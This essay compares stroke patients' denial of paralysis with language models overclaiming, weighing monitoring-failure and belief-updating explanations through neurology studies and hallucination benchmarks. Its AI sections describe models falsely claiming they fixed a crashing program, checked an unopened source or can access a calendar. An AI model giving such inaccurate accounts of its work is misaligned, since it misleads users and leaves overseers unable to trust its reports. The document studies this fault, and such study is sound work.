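# Monitoring failure and belief-updating failure as explanations of overclaiming by language models

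## Unawareness of paralysis and overclaiming by language models

Anosognosia for hemiplegia is unawareness or denial of paralysis on one side of the body, usually the left, after a stroke. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined "anosognosia" in 1914 to describe two patients who did not seem to know that their left limbs had stopped working. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) recounts that Babinski excluded people with dementia and concluded that the remaining patients were not pretending.

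Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make an outwardly similar mistake called overclaiming. A model overclaims when it states or implies that it can do something it cannot do, or that it has done something it has not. Neurologists have two families of explanation for the patients' unawareness. On the monitoring-failure account, it persists because the brain never produces a signal that the movement has failed. On the belief-updating account, the brain registers the failure, but the patient's belief about the arm does not change. Both accounts concern how information moves through a system, so one can ask which better fits a piece of software. The comparison does not require models to be conscious or to have anything like brain damage.

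### The patients

Blakeslee (2005), in *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem of the Mind*, describes Anna Berti, a neuroscientist at the University of Turin, questioning a patient whose left arm is paralysed. Berti asks whether the patient can raise the arm. The patient says yes, but the arm doesn't move. Berti asks whether she is raising it now, and the patient says yes again. In an exchange from Pia and Berti (2015), *Anosognosia*, a doctor asks a patient with complete left-sided paralysis to reach for the doctor's hand, then asks whether the patient has done it. The patient replies, "Yes, I have."

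Some patients deny their paralysis but admit that a reach failed. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, a study of 16 stroke patients, used an interview that ends with the same request to touch the examiner's hand. Patients who deny the paralysis score 2 if they also deny that the reach failed, and 1 if they admit it. Both groups count as anosognosic, even though patients who score 1 have just reported a failure that contradicts their belief that they are not paralyzed.

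The reported rate of anosognosia depends heavily on when doctors test for it and how strictly they define it. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed patients with a weak or paralysed left arm after a right-hemisphere stroke. They counted patients as anosognosic only if they failed to acknowledge the weakness when asked directly about the limb. About three days after the stroke, 32% of the 50 patients examined met this definition. The rate was 18% at one week and 5% at six months. The six-month figure is one patient out of 19, five of whom had by then largely recovered their strength. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, cite rates from 13% to 58% after right-hemisphere damage, and from 10% to about 32% in studies that exclude patients who acknowledge the weakness when asked.

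Anosognosia is linked to right-hemisphere damage, but the link is probably weaker than textbooks once described. Damage to the left hemisphere often impairs language, and patients who cannot follow an interview are left out of the count. Simioni and colleagues describe one group of left-hemisphere patients in which a verbal interview found anosognosia in 10%, while a test using drawings of everyday actions found it in up to 40%. Evidence also comes from epilepsy clinics, where doctors can put one hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes by injecting a barbiturate into the artery that feeds it. In an early study of eight people, all eight remembered the resulting weakness after the left hemisphere had been put to sleep, and none did after the right. Later studies found a much smaller gap. In one of them, 94% were unaware of the weakness after the right-sided injection and 86% after the left.

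Unawareness can also be intermittent or partial. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes patients who correctly report their paralysis and then deny it moments later. Others admit that their left hand is hard to move but insist that they have no trouble in daily life. Some are aware of paralysis in the leg but not the arm; the reverse is rarer. What patients say can also differ from how they behave. Some may deny the paralysis but sensibly stay in bed, and others may admit it but act as if it did not exist.

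The unawareness can be specific to the paralysis. Langer and Bogousslavsky mention patients who knew about their phlebitis, back pain or hernia. Vocat and colleagues asked patients to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could carry out simple actions, such as drinking from a glass or opening a bottle, and compared the ratings with a clinician's. Many patients overrated their ability to perform actions that needed the paralysed arm, but none overrated what they could do with the good hand alone. Anosognosia was also not associated with an optimistic temperament or with poor estimates of a non-motor skill (how many animals one can name in a minute). A general habit of self-flattery would not produce this pattern. That explanation is harder to dismiss for language models, because their training may well give them a confident tone about everything.

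The same ratings give a first indication of how a failed attempt affects the belief. Three days after the stroke, 69% of patients overrated themselves before trying the action, 54% just after trying, and 47% a quarter of an hour later. Roughly a week after the stroke, the figures were 52%, 53% and 55%. The attempt therefore seems to have corrected some patients' beliefs early on but hardly any later, although by then patients had had days of ordinary life in which to discover their paralysis. The groups were small and only partly overlapped, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

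### What counts as overclaiming

A patient's answers to the doctor's questions have close counterparts in a language model's claims. The answer to "Can you raise your arm?" is a prediction, like a model's claim, before it starts, that it will be able to fix a bug in a program. The answer to "Have you done it?" is a report on a finished attempt, like a model's claim that the program now works when it still crashes, or that it has checked a source it never opened. A model can also make claims about its general abilities, such as telling a user that it can read their calendar when it has no connection to any calendar. This is closer to a patient's answer when someone asks whether anything is wrong with the arm.

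A model's forecasts of success and its later claims of success need not be equally accurate. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave three models from 2024 sets of ten multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the model answered all ten and then estimated how many it had got right. In another, it read the questions and estimated how many it could get right, without answering. On expert-level physics, where Claude 3 Sonnet answered only about a quarter correctly, its estimates after answering missed the true score by 65 percentage points on average, while its forecasts missed by about 17. Its self-assessment was far worse when it had just done the work, which is not what one would expect if it were drawing on its experience of the attempt. These models are long out of date, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still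 a good reason not to treat a forecast as a substitute for a claim of success, or vice versa.

### How often current models guess

Overclaiming has persisted as models have improved. One regularly updated measure is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, the rate is the share it answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer or giving a partly correct answer.

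On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported the rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All of these models are among the strongest available or soon to be released, so the differences have little to do with some being primitive.

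Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50%, but it got only about 17 of every hundred questions wrong and about 65 right. These figures follow from its rate and its net score of 48 on the test (the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong). Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 guesses more but also knows more, and a user might reasonably prefer either model.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) have the model work from memory and instruct it to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A wrong answer therefore counts as a kind of claim, since a model that answers implies that it knows. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and each model goes through them once, without tools. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised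 the question set in October, it dropped questions that had become too easy, so the new rates can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

But the test covers a small part of overclaiming. It doesn't give the model a task it could falsely report as finished, ask for a forecast, or show the model its wrong answers to see whether it becomes more careful. A low rate also doesn't prove good self-knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Most importantly, the 59% is compatible with either account, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model had no internal sign of its own ignorance or had one and answered anyway.

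### Overconfidence and discrimination

Tests that do ask for forecasts can go wrong in two separate ways, and one example illustrates both measures. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and solves five. Beforehand, it gave a 0.9 probability of success to each task it later solved and 0.8 to each task it later failed.

Overconfidence is average predicted success minus average actual success. The average forecast is 0.85 and the model solved half the tasks, so overconfidence is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35, which is large. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. In all 25 possible pairs of a success and a failure here, the success has the higher forecast, so AUROC is 1, the best possible score. Random forecasts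 would score 0.5 on average.

This model's forecasts show exactly which tasks it can't do, even though they are far too high overall. By contrast, a model that forecasts 0.5 for all ten tasks has zero overconfidence, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which task to hand to someone else.

The two faults require different fixes. Anyone with a record of the first model's results can subtract 0.35 from every forecast, which gives 0.55 and 0.45. This removes the overconfidence and preserves the ordering. No such subtraction helps with the second model, because its forecasts contain no information to recover. Merely training a model to sound humbler may improve its overconfidence score without changing its discrimination.

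### Never noticed, or noticed and not learned from

Neither measure settles which account is right, because both measure forecasts, and the accounts differ on what happens after an attempt fails. If the system never detects the failure, the fault lies in what neuroscientists call the comparator, the process that compares an action's expected result with its actual one. If the system detects the failure but learns nothing from it, the comparator has worked and the fault comes later, perhaps because the evidence gets too little weight against the system's prior beliefs.

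Patients who were shown that they had failed to move held to their belief, Langer and Bogousslavsky write, although some clinicians had expected this to change their minds. When challenged, the patients' explanations could become more elaborate. Other patients become aware of the paralysis only when they try to move. Beccherle and colleagues distinguish them from patients who can say that they have had a stroke but go on claiming to move whatever happens, and hold that the two groups need different rehabilitation. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* likewise treats awareness that appears only during an attempt as a separate clinical problem with its own safety risks, because a patient who discovers the paralysis on standing up is already in danger.

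A model may report that a program works when the program crashes. If the model produces no signal of the failure, the remedy is to supply one. Its developers can have it run the program and read the error message before it reports, or train it to detect its own mistakes. If the model instead has the error message and acknowledges the crash, but then gives the next program of the same kind a 0.9 chance of working, more error messages will not help much. The developers would do better to change how past failures affect the forecast, for instance by calculating it from the model's record instead of asking the model for it.

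An intermediate possibility is that the model registers the failure internally but the information never reaches its report. In that case, the easiest remedy may be to read the signal directly from the model's internal activity. Several of these faults could also be present in one model, as Langer and Bogousslavsky think is likely in patients, so a repair that fails on its own may still work when combined with another.

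## The comparator account, in which no mismatch signal is produced

Most versions of the monitoring-failure account start from a standard model of how healthy people control their movements. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, used the model to explain neurological conditions from phantom limbs to hands that pick things up against their owner's will. In this model, people normally notice a failed movement because the feedback differs from what the brain predicted. On this account, a patient with anosognosia gets no sign that the arm has not moved because the brain doesn't make that comparison, or lacks either the prediction or the feedback.

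Suppose someone wants to raise an arm by 30 centimetres.

1. The brain computes a motor command, u, and sends it to the muscles.
2. A copy of the command, the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which is a learned mapping from commands to their usual consequences. Its output, F(u), is the predicted feedback: here, the feel and sight of an arm 30 centimetres higher.
3. The arm moves, and the eyes, skin and joints send back the actual feedback, y.
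4. The comparator takes the difference, e = y − F(u). This is the mismatch signal.
5. If e is small, the motor system uses it to adjust the movement, and the person notices nothing. If e is larger than some threshold, the person becomes aware that something has gone wrong.

If the arm rises by 29 centimetres, e is −1 and nobody would notice. If the arm is paralysed, y is 0 and e is −30, which should be easy to notice. Real feedback contains far more than one number, but the same logic applies.

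Before the arm moves, the forward model also predicts where the command will take it, so the motor system can correct a bad command without waiting for feedback. This matters for anosognosia because the prediction can exist whether or not the muscles respond.

### Why people usually feel the movement they predicted

Awareness of a movement seems to come mostly from F(u), with y affecting it only when the two differ greatly. One reason to think so is that people are aware of starting a movement about 80 milliseconds before it begins, as Blakemore and colleagues note, and there is no feedback from the movement at that point.

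False feedback gives more direct evidence. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, had people trace lines on a tablet while a mirror hid their hand and showed them a line from a computer screen instead. On some trials, the computer altered the line's direction, so people had to move their hand off course to draw a line that looked straight. They managed this, but their reports afterwards indicated that they were unaware of it. Their motor systems must have registered e, since their hands corrected for it, but the correction did not reach awareness.

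In another experiment that Blakemore and colleagues describe, people used one hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second robot stroke their other palm with a piece of foam. The experimenters secretly delayed the stroke by up to 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more the stroke tickled, because the forward model had not predicted the delay and so cancelled less of the sensation. Nobody noticed a delay, so here too a mismatch changed what people felt without their knowing that there was one.

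How large e must be before people notice it depends on the task. When people steer a cursor with a hand they cannot see, *The psychology of volition* puts the limit at about 15 degrees of deviation. In a tracking task, *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* found that people could not tell a 20-degree rotation from none, even though it made their tracking worse. They did notice a 60-degree rotation. People do better when they are watching for a distortion. Preston and Newport (2014), in *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, asked 22 healthy people to judge after every reach whether the cursor had shown their own movement or one that a computer had altered. They detected about 45% of 8-degree distortions and 72% of 12-degree ones.

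Some insensitivity is probably useful, because people would be overwhelmed if every minor correction reached awareness. In *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou regard anosognosia as an exaggerated form of this normal insensitivity. Healthy people feel the movement they predicted and overlook small errors. Patients with anosognosia do the same, but they overlook that they didn't move at all.

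### Heilman, Frith and Berti on where the signal is lost

The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients never form an intention to move the paralysed arm. Without a command there is no efference copy, so the forward model predicts an arm at rest. The arm is at rest, so F(u), y and e are all zero, and a healthy comparator has no mismatch to detect. This explains why a patient might fail to discover the paralysis, but it does much less to explain why some patients insist that the arm has just moved, as Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out, because nothing in the proposal would generate the feeling of a movement.

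Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert, in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action* (2000), hold that the intention is intact and the feedback is missing. They group anosognosia with phantom limbs, as an illusion of movement that comes from motor commands instead of sensory signals. The patient issues the motor command u, the forward model predicts a raised arm, and the patient has the normal experience of having started to raise it. But the sensory feedback y never arrives, so there is nothing to subtract the prediction from. The stroke may have damaged sensory areas, or the patient may have neglect, a common result of right-hemisphere strokes that leaves patients failing to notice or respond to things on their left.

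Anna Berti's group in Turin thinks that the comparator itself is damaged. In *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits*, Berti, Garbarini and Pia (2015) write that when a patient's predictions cannot be compared with sensory feedback, normal intentions give rise to a false belief of having moved. The group's main anatomical evidence is a 2005 lesion study that linked anosognosia to damage in premotor cortex (Brodmann areas 6 and 44). The supplementary motor area, which helps to form intentions, was typically spared. According to the review *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, damage to the monitoring regions would explain the denial, and the surviving intention regions would explain the feeling of having moved.

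The Turin group gives neglect no causal role in anosognosia, since each can occur without the other. Cold water in the ear, which stimulates the balance system, can make anosognosia disappear for a short time. The group thinks this stimulation briefly drives what is left of the comparator hard enough for it to work.

The proposals make different predictions about what a patient intends and feels, and about what happens when the patient sees the arm stay still.

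| Proposal | Intention to move the paralysed arm | Felt movement | Effect of seeing the arm stay still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman | Missing | None, because the brain predicts no movement | None, unless the patient also tries to move |
| Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert | Intact | Yes, from the prediction | Should restore awareness, if the sight of the arm gets through |
| Berti and colleagues | Intact | Yes, from the prediction | Little during an attempt, because the comparator cannot use it |

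### Do patients still intend to move the arm?

The physiological evidence for a missing intention comes from one man with anosognosia. In 1994, Gold, Adair, Jacobs and Heilman reported the electrical activity of people's chest muscles when asked to squeeze a grip meter. Each half of the brain drives the chest muscles on both sides of the body, so an attempt to squeeze with either hand should make both sides contract, even if the hand is paralysed. This happened in all the control participants. The patient's chest muscles contracted on both sides when he used his good hand, but on neither side when the researchers asked him to use the weak one, so he did not seem to be trying to squeeze with it.

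Berti's group later questioned whether he was really anosognosic. According to the clinical description, he could squeeze the meter with the affected hand, so his paralysis was incomplete, and it is hard to say how wrong a patient is about a movement he can partly make. The objection also matters for the theory, because if he could squeeze with that hand, he must have been able to form the intention at least some of the time.

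Two other recordings suggest the opposite. In 1995, Hildebrandt and Zieger described a 59-year-old woman with anosognosia after a large right-hemisphere haemorrhage. When she imagined moving or tried to use her paralysed hand, the muscle activity and skin conductance of the paralysed limb changed, although the arm never moved. In 2007, Berti's group compared one patient with anosognosia, one patient aware of being paralysed and one healthy person. They recorded from the trapezius, an upper back and neck muscle that becomes active on the side of the arm a person intends to reach with. All three activated the left trapezius when asked to reach with the left arm. Such patients' behaviour gives the same impression. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a description of a patient, CR, who attempted the movements her examiner requested and after a few seconds "appeared to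 be satisfied with her performance".

This evidence comes from one patient on one side and two on the other, and muscle activity is only indirect evidence of an intention. If Heilman is right that the comparator is healthy and lacks only an intention as input, getting the patient to try to move should restore awareness. Adair and colleagues tested this in 1997 in four people with epilepsy, using barbiturate injections to induce both paralysis and unawareness of it. Three became more aware after trying to move the arm. The fourth became aware only after both trying and seeing the result. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou take the fourth case to mean that the critical problem is in noticing the discrepancy rather than in forming the intention. Four people are too few to establish either interpretation.

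Vocat and colleagues' ratings give Heilman's prediction some support at three days after the stroke, when trying to move made some patients aware of their paralysis, but not at one week. If the comparator were healthy and needed only an intention to move, trying to move should still have corrected patients at one week.

A patient who intends a movement should also be able to represent it accurately. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis tested this in 2009 with a wooden handle, half pink and half yellow, which they showed at various angles. Participants said which half their thumb would touch if they grasped the handle, and later they grasped it. A paralysed hand can't do this, but the mirror image of the good hand's grip shows what it would have done. The study had eight patients with anosognosia, ten paralysed patients without it and 22 healthy people. Stated and actual grips agreed about 80% of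 the time in both patient groups, less often than in the healthy people. The two patient groups did not differ, so poor planning alone can't explain anosognosia.

The most convincing evidence that patients plan the movement comes from their good hand. When healthy people draw a line with one hand and a circle with the other, the line bulges towards an oval, because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) asked blindfolded participants to draw lines with the right hand and circles with the left for 12 seconds at a time. They tested three patients with anosognosia, five who knew they were paralysed and ten healthy people. A tablet recorded how far the right hand strayed sideways from a vertical line.

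Although their left hands did not move, the patients with anosognosia drew lines that bulged about as much as those of the healthy people. All three showed the effect individually, and none of the five aware patients did. Imagining the circles produced no reliable bulge in any group, so the patients with anosognosia were doing more than picturing a movement. On a scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (very good), they rated their left hand's drawing at 3, 4 and 4, while the examiner rated it 0 each time. *Temporal coupling due to illusory movements in bimanual actions* (Pia, Garbarini and colleagues, 2013) reports similar interference in the timing of reaches. The good hand took longer to reach an easy target when the paralysed hand was supposedly going to a difficult one.

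Garbarini and colleagues also tested two patients with motor neglect, who have normal strength in the left hand but hardly use it. Researchers often attribute motor neglect to a lack of intention, the same cause Heilman proposes for anosognosia. These two patients drew with the right hand alone, and their lines did not bulge. A missing intention seems to produce a different disorder from anosognosia, although nobody asked the two patients what they knew about their underused hand.

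The comparison with the aware patients is complicated by the fact that they knew the left hand was paralysed and may not have tried to move it. If so, the other patients planned the movement because they falsely believed they could make it, and the plan need not be the source of that belief. Garbarini and colleagues suggest that the aware patients' motor systems may have learned the paralysis over time. This would fit the model, since a forward model learns from its mismatches. Blakemore and colleagues give the same explanation for why many amputees can at first move a phantom limb but later lose the ability. A patient without a mismatch signal could not learn in this way and would go on predicting movement.

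### Do patients detect the mismatch?

If patients do intend to move, the fault must lie in the feedback, the comparison or what follows it. Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, came closest to testing the mismatch itself. They studied eight paralysed patients, four with anosognosia and four without, and put a realistic rubber hand in place of each patient's left hand so they could control what the patients saw. Sometimes they told the patient to move the hand. At other times they said an experimenter would move it, or led the patient to expect no movement. Then they asked whether the hand had moved.

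When the rubber hand stayed still, the patients with anosognosia tended to say that it had moved if they had meant to move it themselves. If they had expected someone else to move it, they could report that it hadn't moved. The patients without anosognosia did not claim that a still hand had moved, whatever they had expected. This pattern is striking, but it comes from very few people. The reported statistic, U = 16, is the highest possible with four people in each group and one score per person, and would mean that the groups did not overlap at all. The reported P value of less than 0.001 is puzzling, because an exact test on eight such scores cannot give a P value below 1 in 70.

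This result counts against Heilman's proposal, which implies that the patients had no intention for the instruction to arouse. It also makes neglect an unlikely explanation, because the same patients saw the same hand in the same place and correctly reported that it was still when they had not planned to move it. Garbarini and colleagues' data raise a similar problem for lost feedback. Two of their three patients with anosognosia had normal position sense in the left arm on clinical testing, but still reported, while blindfolded, that the hand was drawing circles. Lost feedback may contribute in other patients, such as the third, who had severe loss of both touch and position sense.

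Berti's proposal does better, but the rubber-hand experiment does not prove it. Fotopoulou and colleagues describe intention as dominating the sensory evidence. This could happen, and the patient would answer yes, if the comparator were broken. The same would follow if the comparator worked but its output carried too little weight, which is the possibility the predictive-coding account develops.

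One patient's case gives reason to doubt that the comparator is always broken. GG, whom Preston and Newport describe from an earlier study, was unaware of his left-sided paralysis and, unusually, also of errors he made with his good right arm. This allowed the researchers to distort what he saw of a hand that could move. GG made crude corrections to his reaches, sometimes with large secondary movements, but never reported a distortion or a correction. Paralysed patients with neglect but no anosognosia detected at least some of the larger distortions. A destroyed comparator could not have guided GG's corrections, so his case looks more like a readout failure, in which information is present in a system but does not reach its reports.

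Preston and Newport propose that the threshold for awareness has risen so far that even the mismatch from a motionless arm falls below it. They reason that the threshold must exceed the ordinary noise in the motor system, or people would keep disowning their own movements, and that brain damage adds noise. To test part of this, they had their healthy participants make 80 reaches while the cursor strayed at random by 2 to 10 degrees to either side. In another condition, the 80 reaches had accurate feedback. Participants then judged a new set of reaches, and accepted 68.7% as their own after noisy practice and 62.9% after accurate practice. Their reaching was equally accurate in both conditions.

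A change of six percentage points shows that awareness of errors can shift without any loss of motor skill, but it is much smaller than a failure to notice that an arm has not moved. The increase also did not depend reliably on the size of the distortion, so participants may just have become more willing to answer "self". Still, a raised threshold explains recovery better than a destroyed comparator does, because a threshold can come down again. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) followed 29 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and found that the condition had resolved in 68% by one week. Berti's group could reply that the comparator is only partly damaged and recovers, as they already assume in explaining the cold-water effect.

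Other patients may share GG's trouble with his good arm. In *The 'healthy side' of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Cocchini, Scandola and colleagues (2022) describe a 2014 experiment by Saj, Vocat and Vuilleumier in which five patients with anosognosia performed some actions and imagined others. The patients later had difficulty remembering which actions they had performed and which they had imagined, even for the good arm. This could reflect a general weakness in monitoring actions, or it could be a memory problem, since the patients were asked afterwards.

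Cocchini and colleagues' own experiment is harder to explain by a monitoring fault. They seated 16 patients with right-hemisphere damage in front of a mirror, with their arms under a sheet, while an examiner behind them put her own arms forward where the patients' arms would have been. The patients heard instructions such as "wave", and the examiner either followed them or made an unrelated gesture. The seven less aware patients felt more in control of the arms than the nine more aware ones, with estimated ratings of 5.4 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. This difference appeared for both arms, and a mismatch between instruction and gesture did not affect it. Cocchini and colleagues had predicted that a monitoring fault would increase the sense of control only when instruction and gesture did not match, while an abnormally strong intention would increase it whether or not they matched. The grouping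 was also loose, since only one of the seven less aware patients clearly denied the paralysis in a standard interview.

Brain scans have not settled where the comparator is. Berti's 2005 study pointed to premotor cortex, but other groups have found that the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, matters more. All three of Garbarini and colleagues' patients with anosognosia had damage to the posterior insula, and only one had premotor damage. Preston and Newport say that evidence from healthy people places the comparator in the right parietal lobe, and *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* also says that parietal regions detect mismatches. Preston and Newport can explain this variety, because damage at many sites could add noise and raise the threshold, but their explanation would then fit almost any pattern of lesions.

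### What a missing signal leaves unexplained

A comparator deals with one movement at a time. It can explain why a patient says she has just raised her arm, but it is much less able to explain why she still thinks she can raise it the next morning. Patients fall when they try to get out of bed, and some go on believing they can walk. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, who are sympathetic to the comparator account, conclude that such patients must have additional impairments.

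Other people's testimony raises the same problem. A patient doesn't need a mismatch signal to understand a doctor who says that their arm is paralysed. Someone whose mouth is numb after dental work may not feel that they are dribbling, but they will generally believe a friend who points it out. Losing the signal removes only one of many sources of evidence, so a patient who rejects all the others seems to have trouble evaluating the belief itself, as the two-factor account holds.

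The wording of a question can also matter. In 2004, Marcel and colleagues found that some patients who overrated their own ability to walk recognised the problem when the examiner asked how well he himself would walk if he were in the patient's present state. Both answers depend on the same knowledge of the patient's body, which the same comparison should supply. Awareness could also change when examiners replaced a neutral question about weak arms with a more emotional one, such as whether the arm was ever "naughty". A purely motor theory gives no reason to expect either effect.

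Some patients with anosognosia seem to know more about their paralysis than they say. Given tasks that people usually do with two hands, most patients began as if both hands worked, but some used a one-handed method while still denying the paralysis, so they must have had the information somewhere. A comparator also does not obviously explain emotional indifference, hatred of the paralysed arm or the conviction that it belongs to someone else.

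A recovery that Fotopoulou and three colleagues reported in 2009 fits the account somewhat better. They filmed a severely anosognosic woman as she answered questions about her paralysis and failed to reach with her left hand. When they played her the video, she became aware of the paralysis at once, and the awareness lasted. She was watching herself from outside while she was not trying to move, so no prediction of movement competed with what she saw. That may be why the video worked when seeing her arm directly had not. But the woman later said she had kept hoping she could move, and her mood was markedly lower after she recovered, so motivation may have played some part.

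Defenders of the comparator account have a good reply to the objection that a single faulty comparator could not explain why a patient knows about a paralysed leg but denies a paralysed arm. There may be several comparators, each monitoring one function and perhaps implemented in the same networks that control it. Pia, Spinazzola and colleagues (2014), in *Anosognosia for hemianaesthesia*, studied people who had lost the sense of touch on one side. Eleven of them were also completely or almost completely paralysed on that side and knew it, yet denied the loss of touch. Their lesions differed from those of aware patients mainly in the front part of the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. Pia and colleagues apply the comparator account to touch, suggesting that these patients fail to detect a mismatch between the touch they expect and the touch they receive.

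Separate comparators would explain why unawareness can be so selective. They are harder to reconcile with GG and with the patients of Saj and colleagues, whose difficulties extended to the healthy arm. They also do not explain why a patient disregards falls or testimony, since this evidence does not depend on a comparator.

The hardest cases for this account are patients who do notice the failure. In 2002, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala described NS, a 27-year-old man who had been anosognosic for more than a year after a severe head injury that damaged both frontal lobes. When asked to lift his paralysed arm and leg, he visibly strained and contracted the muscles, then said in surprise, "Oh, dear me, it's not moving." He had formed the intention and detected the mismatch, and he became more aware of his paralysis, but only temporarily.

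## The two-factor account, in which a false belief survives the evidence against it

The two-factor theory of delusion is meant to explain how a belief can survive evidence like the failed movement that NS noticed. According to the theory, a delusion requires two impairments. The first makes a false belief seem plausible, or removes the experience that would contradict it. The second stops the person from rejecting the belief when other evidence counts against it.

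Psychologists developed much of the two-factor theory around the Capgras delusion, in which someone insists that an impostor has taken the place of their husband or wife. Nie, in *Delusional Beliefs, Two-Factor Theories, and Bizarreness* (2016), recounts Brendan Maher's earlier argument that delusions come from normal reasoning about abnormal experience. In Capgras, the abnormality seems to be that the patient recognises the face but lacks the bodily response that a familiar face usually produces, which researchers can measure through the skin's electrical conductance. Four studies found this abnormality in people with the delusion, but some other patients have it without believing that their spouse is an impostor. Something else must therefore be wrong in the patients who do believe it. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay, in *Delusional Belief* (2011), ask two questions about any such delusion: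 what brought the idea to mind, and why did the person accept it despite so much evidence against it?

### Applying the theory to paralysis

Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart (2005), in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*, extended the theory to anosognosia. Earlier explanations had cited poor feedback from the paralysed side and cognitive impairments, and the theory can include both. In a later version, *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion* (2024), the first factor is damage to the motor control system. When the patient tries to move the arm, they have no immediate experience of failing, or perhaps an illusory experience of succeeding. Everyday mishaps still provide evidence of the paralysis, but the second factor prevents the patient from using it. This factor may be an impairment of memory, error detection, working memory or executive function (the ability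 to plan and control one's thinking).

A stroke patient with anosognosia still believes, as they have all their life, that they can raise their left arm, whereas a Capgras patient's belief that their wife is an impostor is new. *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion* therefore classes anosognosia as a continued-belief delusion. The belief was true until the stroke, so the first factor only has to leave it unchanged.

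A comparator failure can be the first factor. Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, list comparator damage alongside neglect and loss of position sense as reasons why a patient may not experience a failed movement. Heilman, Frith or Berti could therefore be right about how patients come to lack this experience, and the two-factor theory could still be true. Its supporters can accept that monitoring failure occurs, but they deny that it is sufficient for anosognosia.

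Aimola Davies and colleagues separate the experience from the belief by imagining two patients. One has lost position sense and feels nothing when the arm fails to move, but works out from other evidence that it is paralysed. The other feels each failure vividly but forms no lasting record of it, so still believes the arm works.

Some patients have a plausible first factor but are not anosognosic. Vocat and colleagues found eight people with the worst possible score for position sense who still mentioned their weakness when asked a general question about their health. Another patient had severe neglect but was fully aware of the paralysis. Presumably, these patients could still draw the right conclusion from what they saw and what people told them.

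A defender of the comparator account could object that the eight patients had the wrong first impairment. They had lost position sense, but a healthy comparator may still have detected the mismatch from the sight of the motionless arm. Patients who feel the arm move and still know that it is paralysed would be more convincing. About a quarter of Vocat and colleagues' patients reported illusions of movement, including many without anosognosia. Three days after the stroke, the illusions were only weakly correlated with anosognosia (0.22, which could be chance), though the correlation rose to 0.40 at one week. This evidence is not decisive, because feeling an arm move by itself may differ from feeling an intended movement succeed, but it suggests that an illusion of movement is not enough to make someone deny being paralysed.

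Some real patients also resemble the imagined patient who feels the failure but keeps the belief. In 1981, Willanger, Danielsen and Ankerhus studied 55 people with right-hemisphere strokes, of whom 25 did not consistently report their paralysis or weakness when questioned. The researchers asked these 25 to move the limb and then to reflect on the attempt. Eleven admitted that they couldn't move it or had difficulty, but usually the admission did not last. The other fourteen still denied the problem after at least three demonstrations. The eleven are good evidence of a fault after the comparator, because they detected the failure and then lost the knowledge. The fourteen could have had that fault, a fault in the comparator itself, or both.

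A patient who accepts that she is paralysed may still hold beliefs that conflict with the paralysis. House and Hodges described an 89-year-old woman who, after a demonstration, rated the strength of her left hand at 0 out of 10 and her left leg at 2. She used a wheelchair, but still insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if the staff would let her.

### Paralysis as something to discover

Some of these ideas go back to Levine's 1990 discovery theory. Levine argued that people do not immediately experience the loss of a function. Patients have to discover their paralysis by observing themselves or by inferring it from what goes wrong. Poor sensation makes this harder, and if a cognitive impairment also interferes with the inference, the patient may never discover the paralysis.

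On this view, everyone starts out unaware of their paralysis, and Vocat and colleagues found some support for that. When they asked patients to recall the onset of the stroke, only 35% could describe their symptoms adequately, and 63% said they had not thought the cause was neurological. From these interviews the researchers estimated that about 60% had been anosognosic in the first hours, compared with 32% at three days. The estimate is rough, because memories of the first hours of a stroke are unreliable. But if it is roughly right, being unaware of a new paralysis is not very unusual, and it is harder to explain why a minority of patients still have not discovered it days later.

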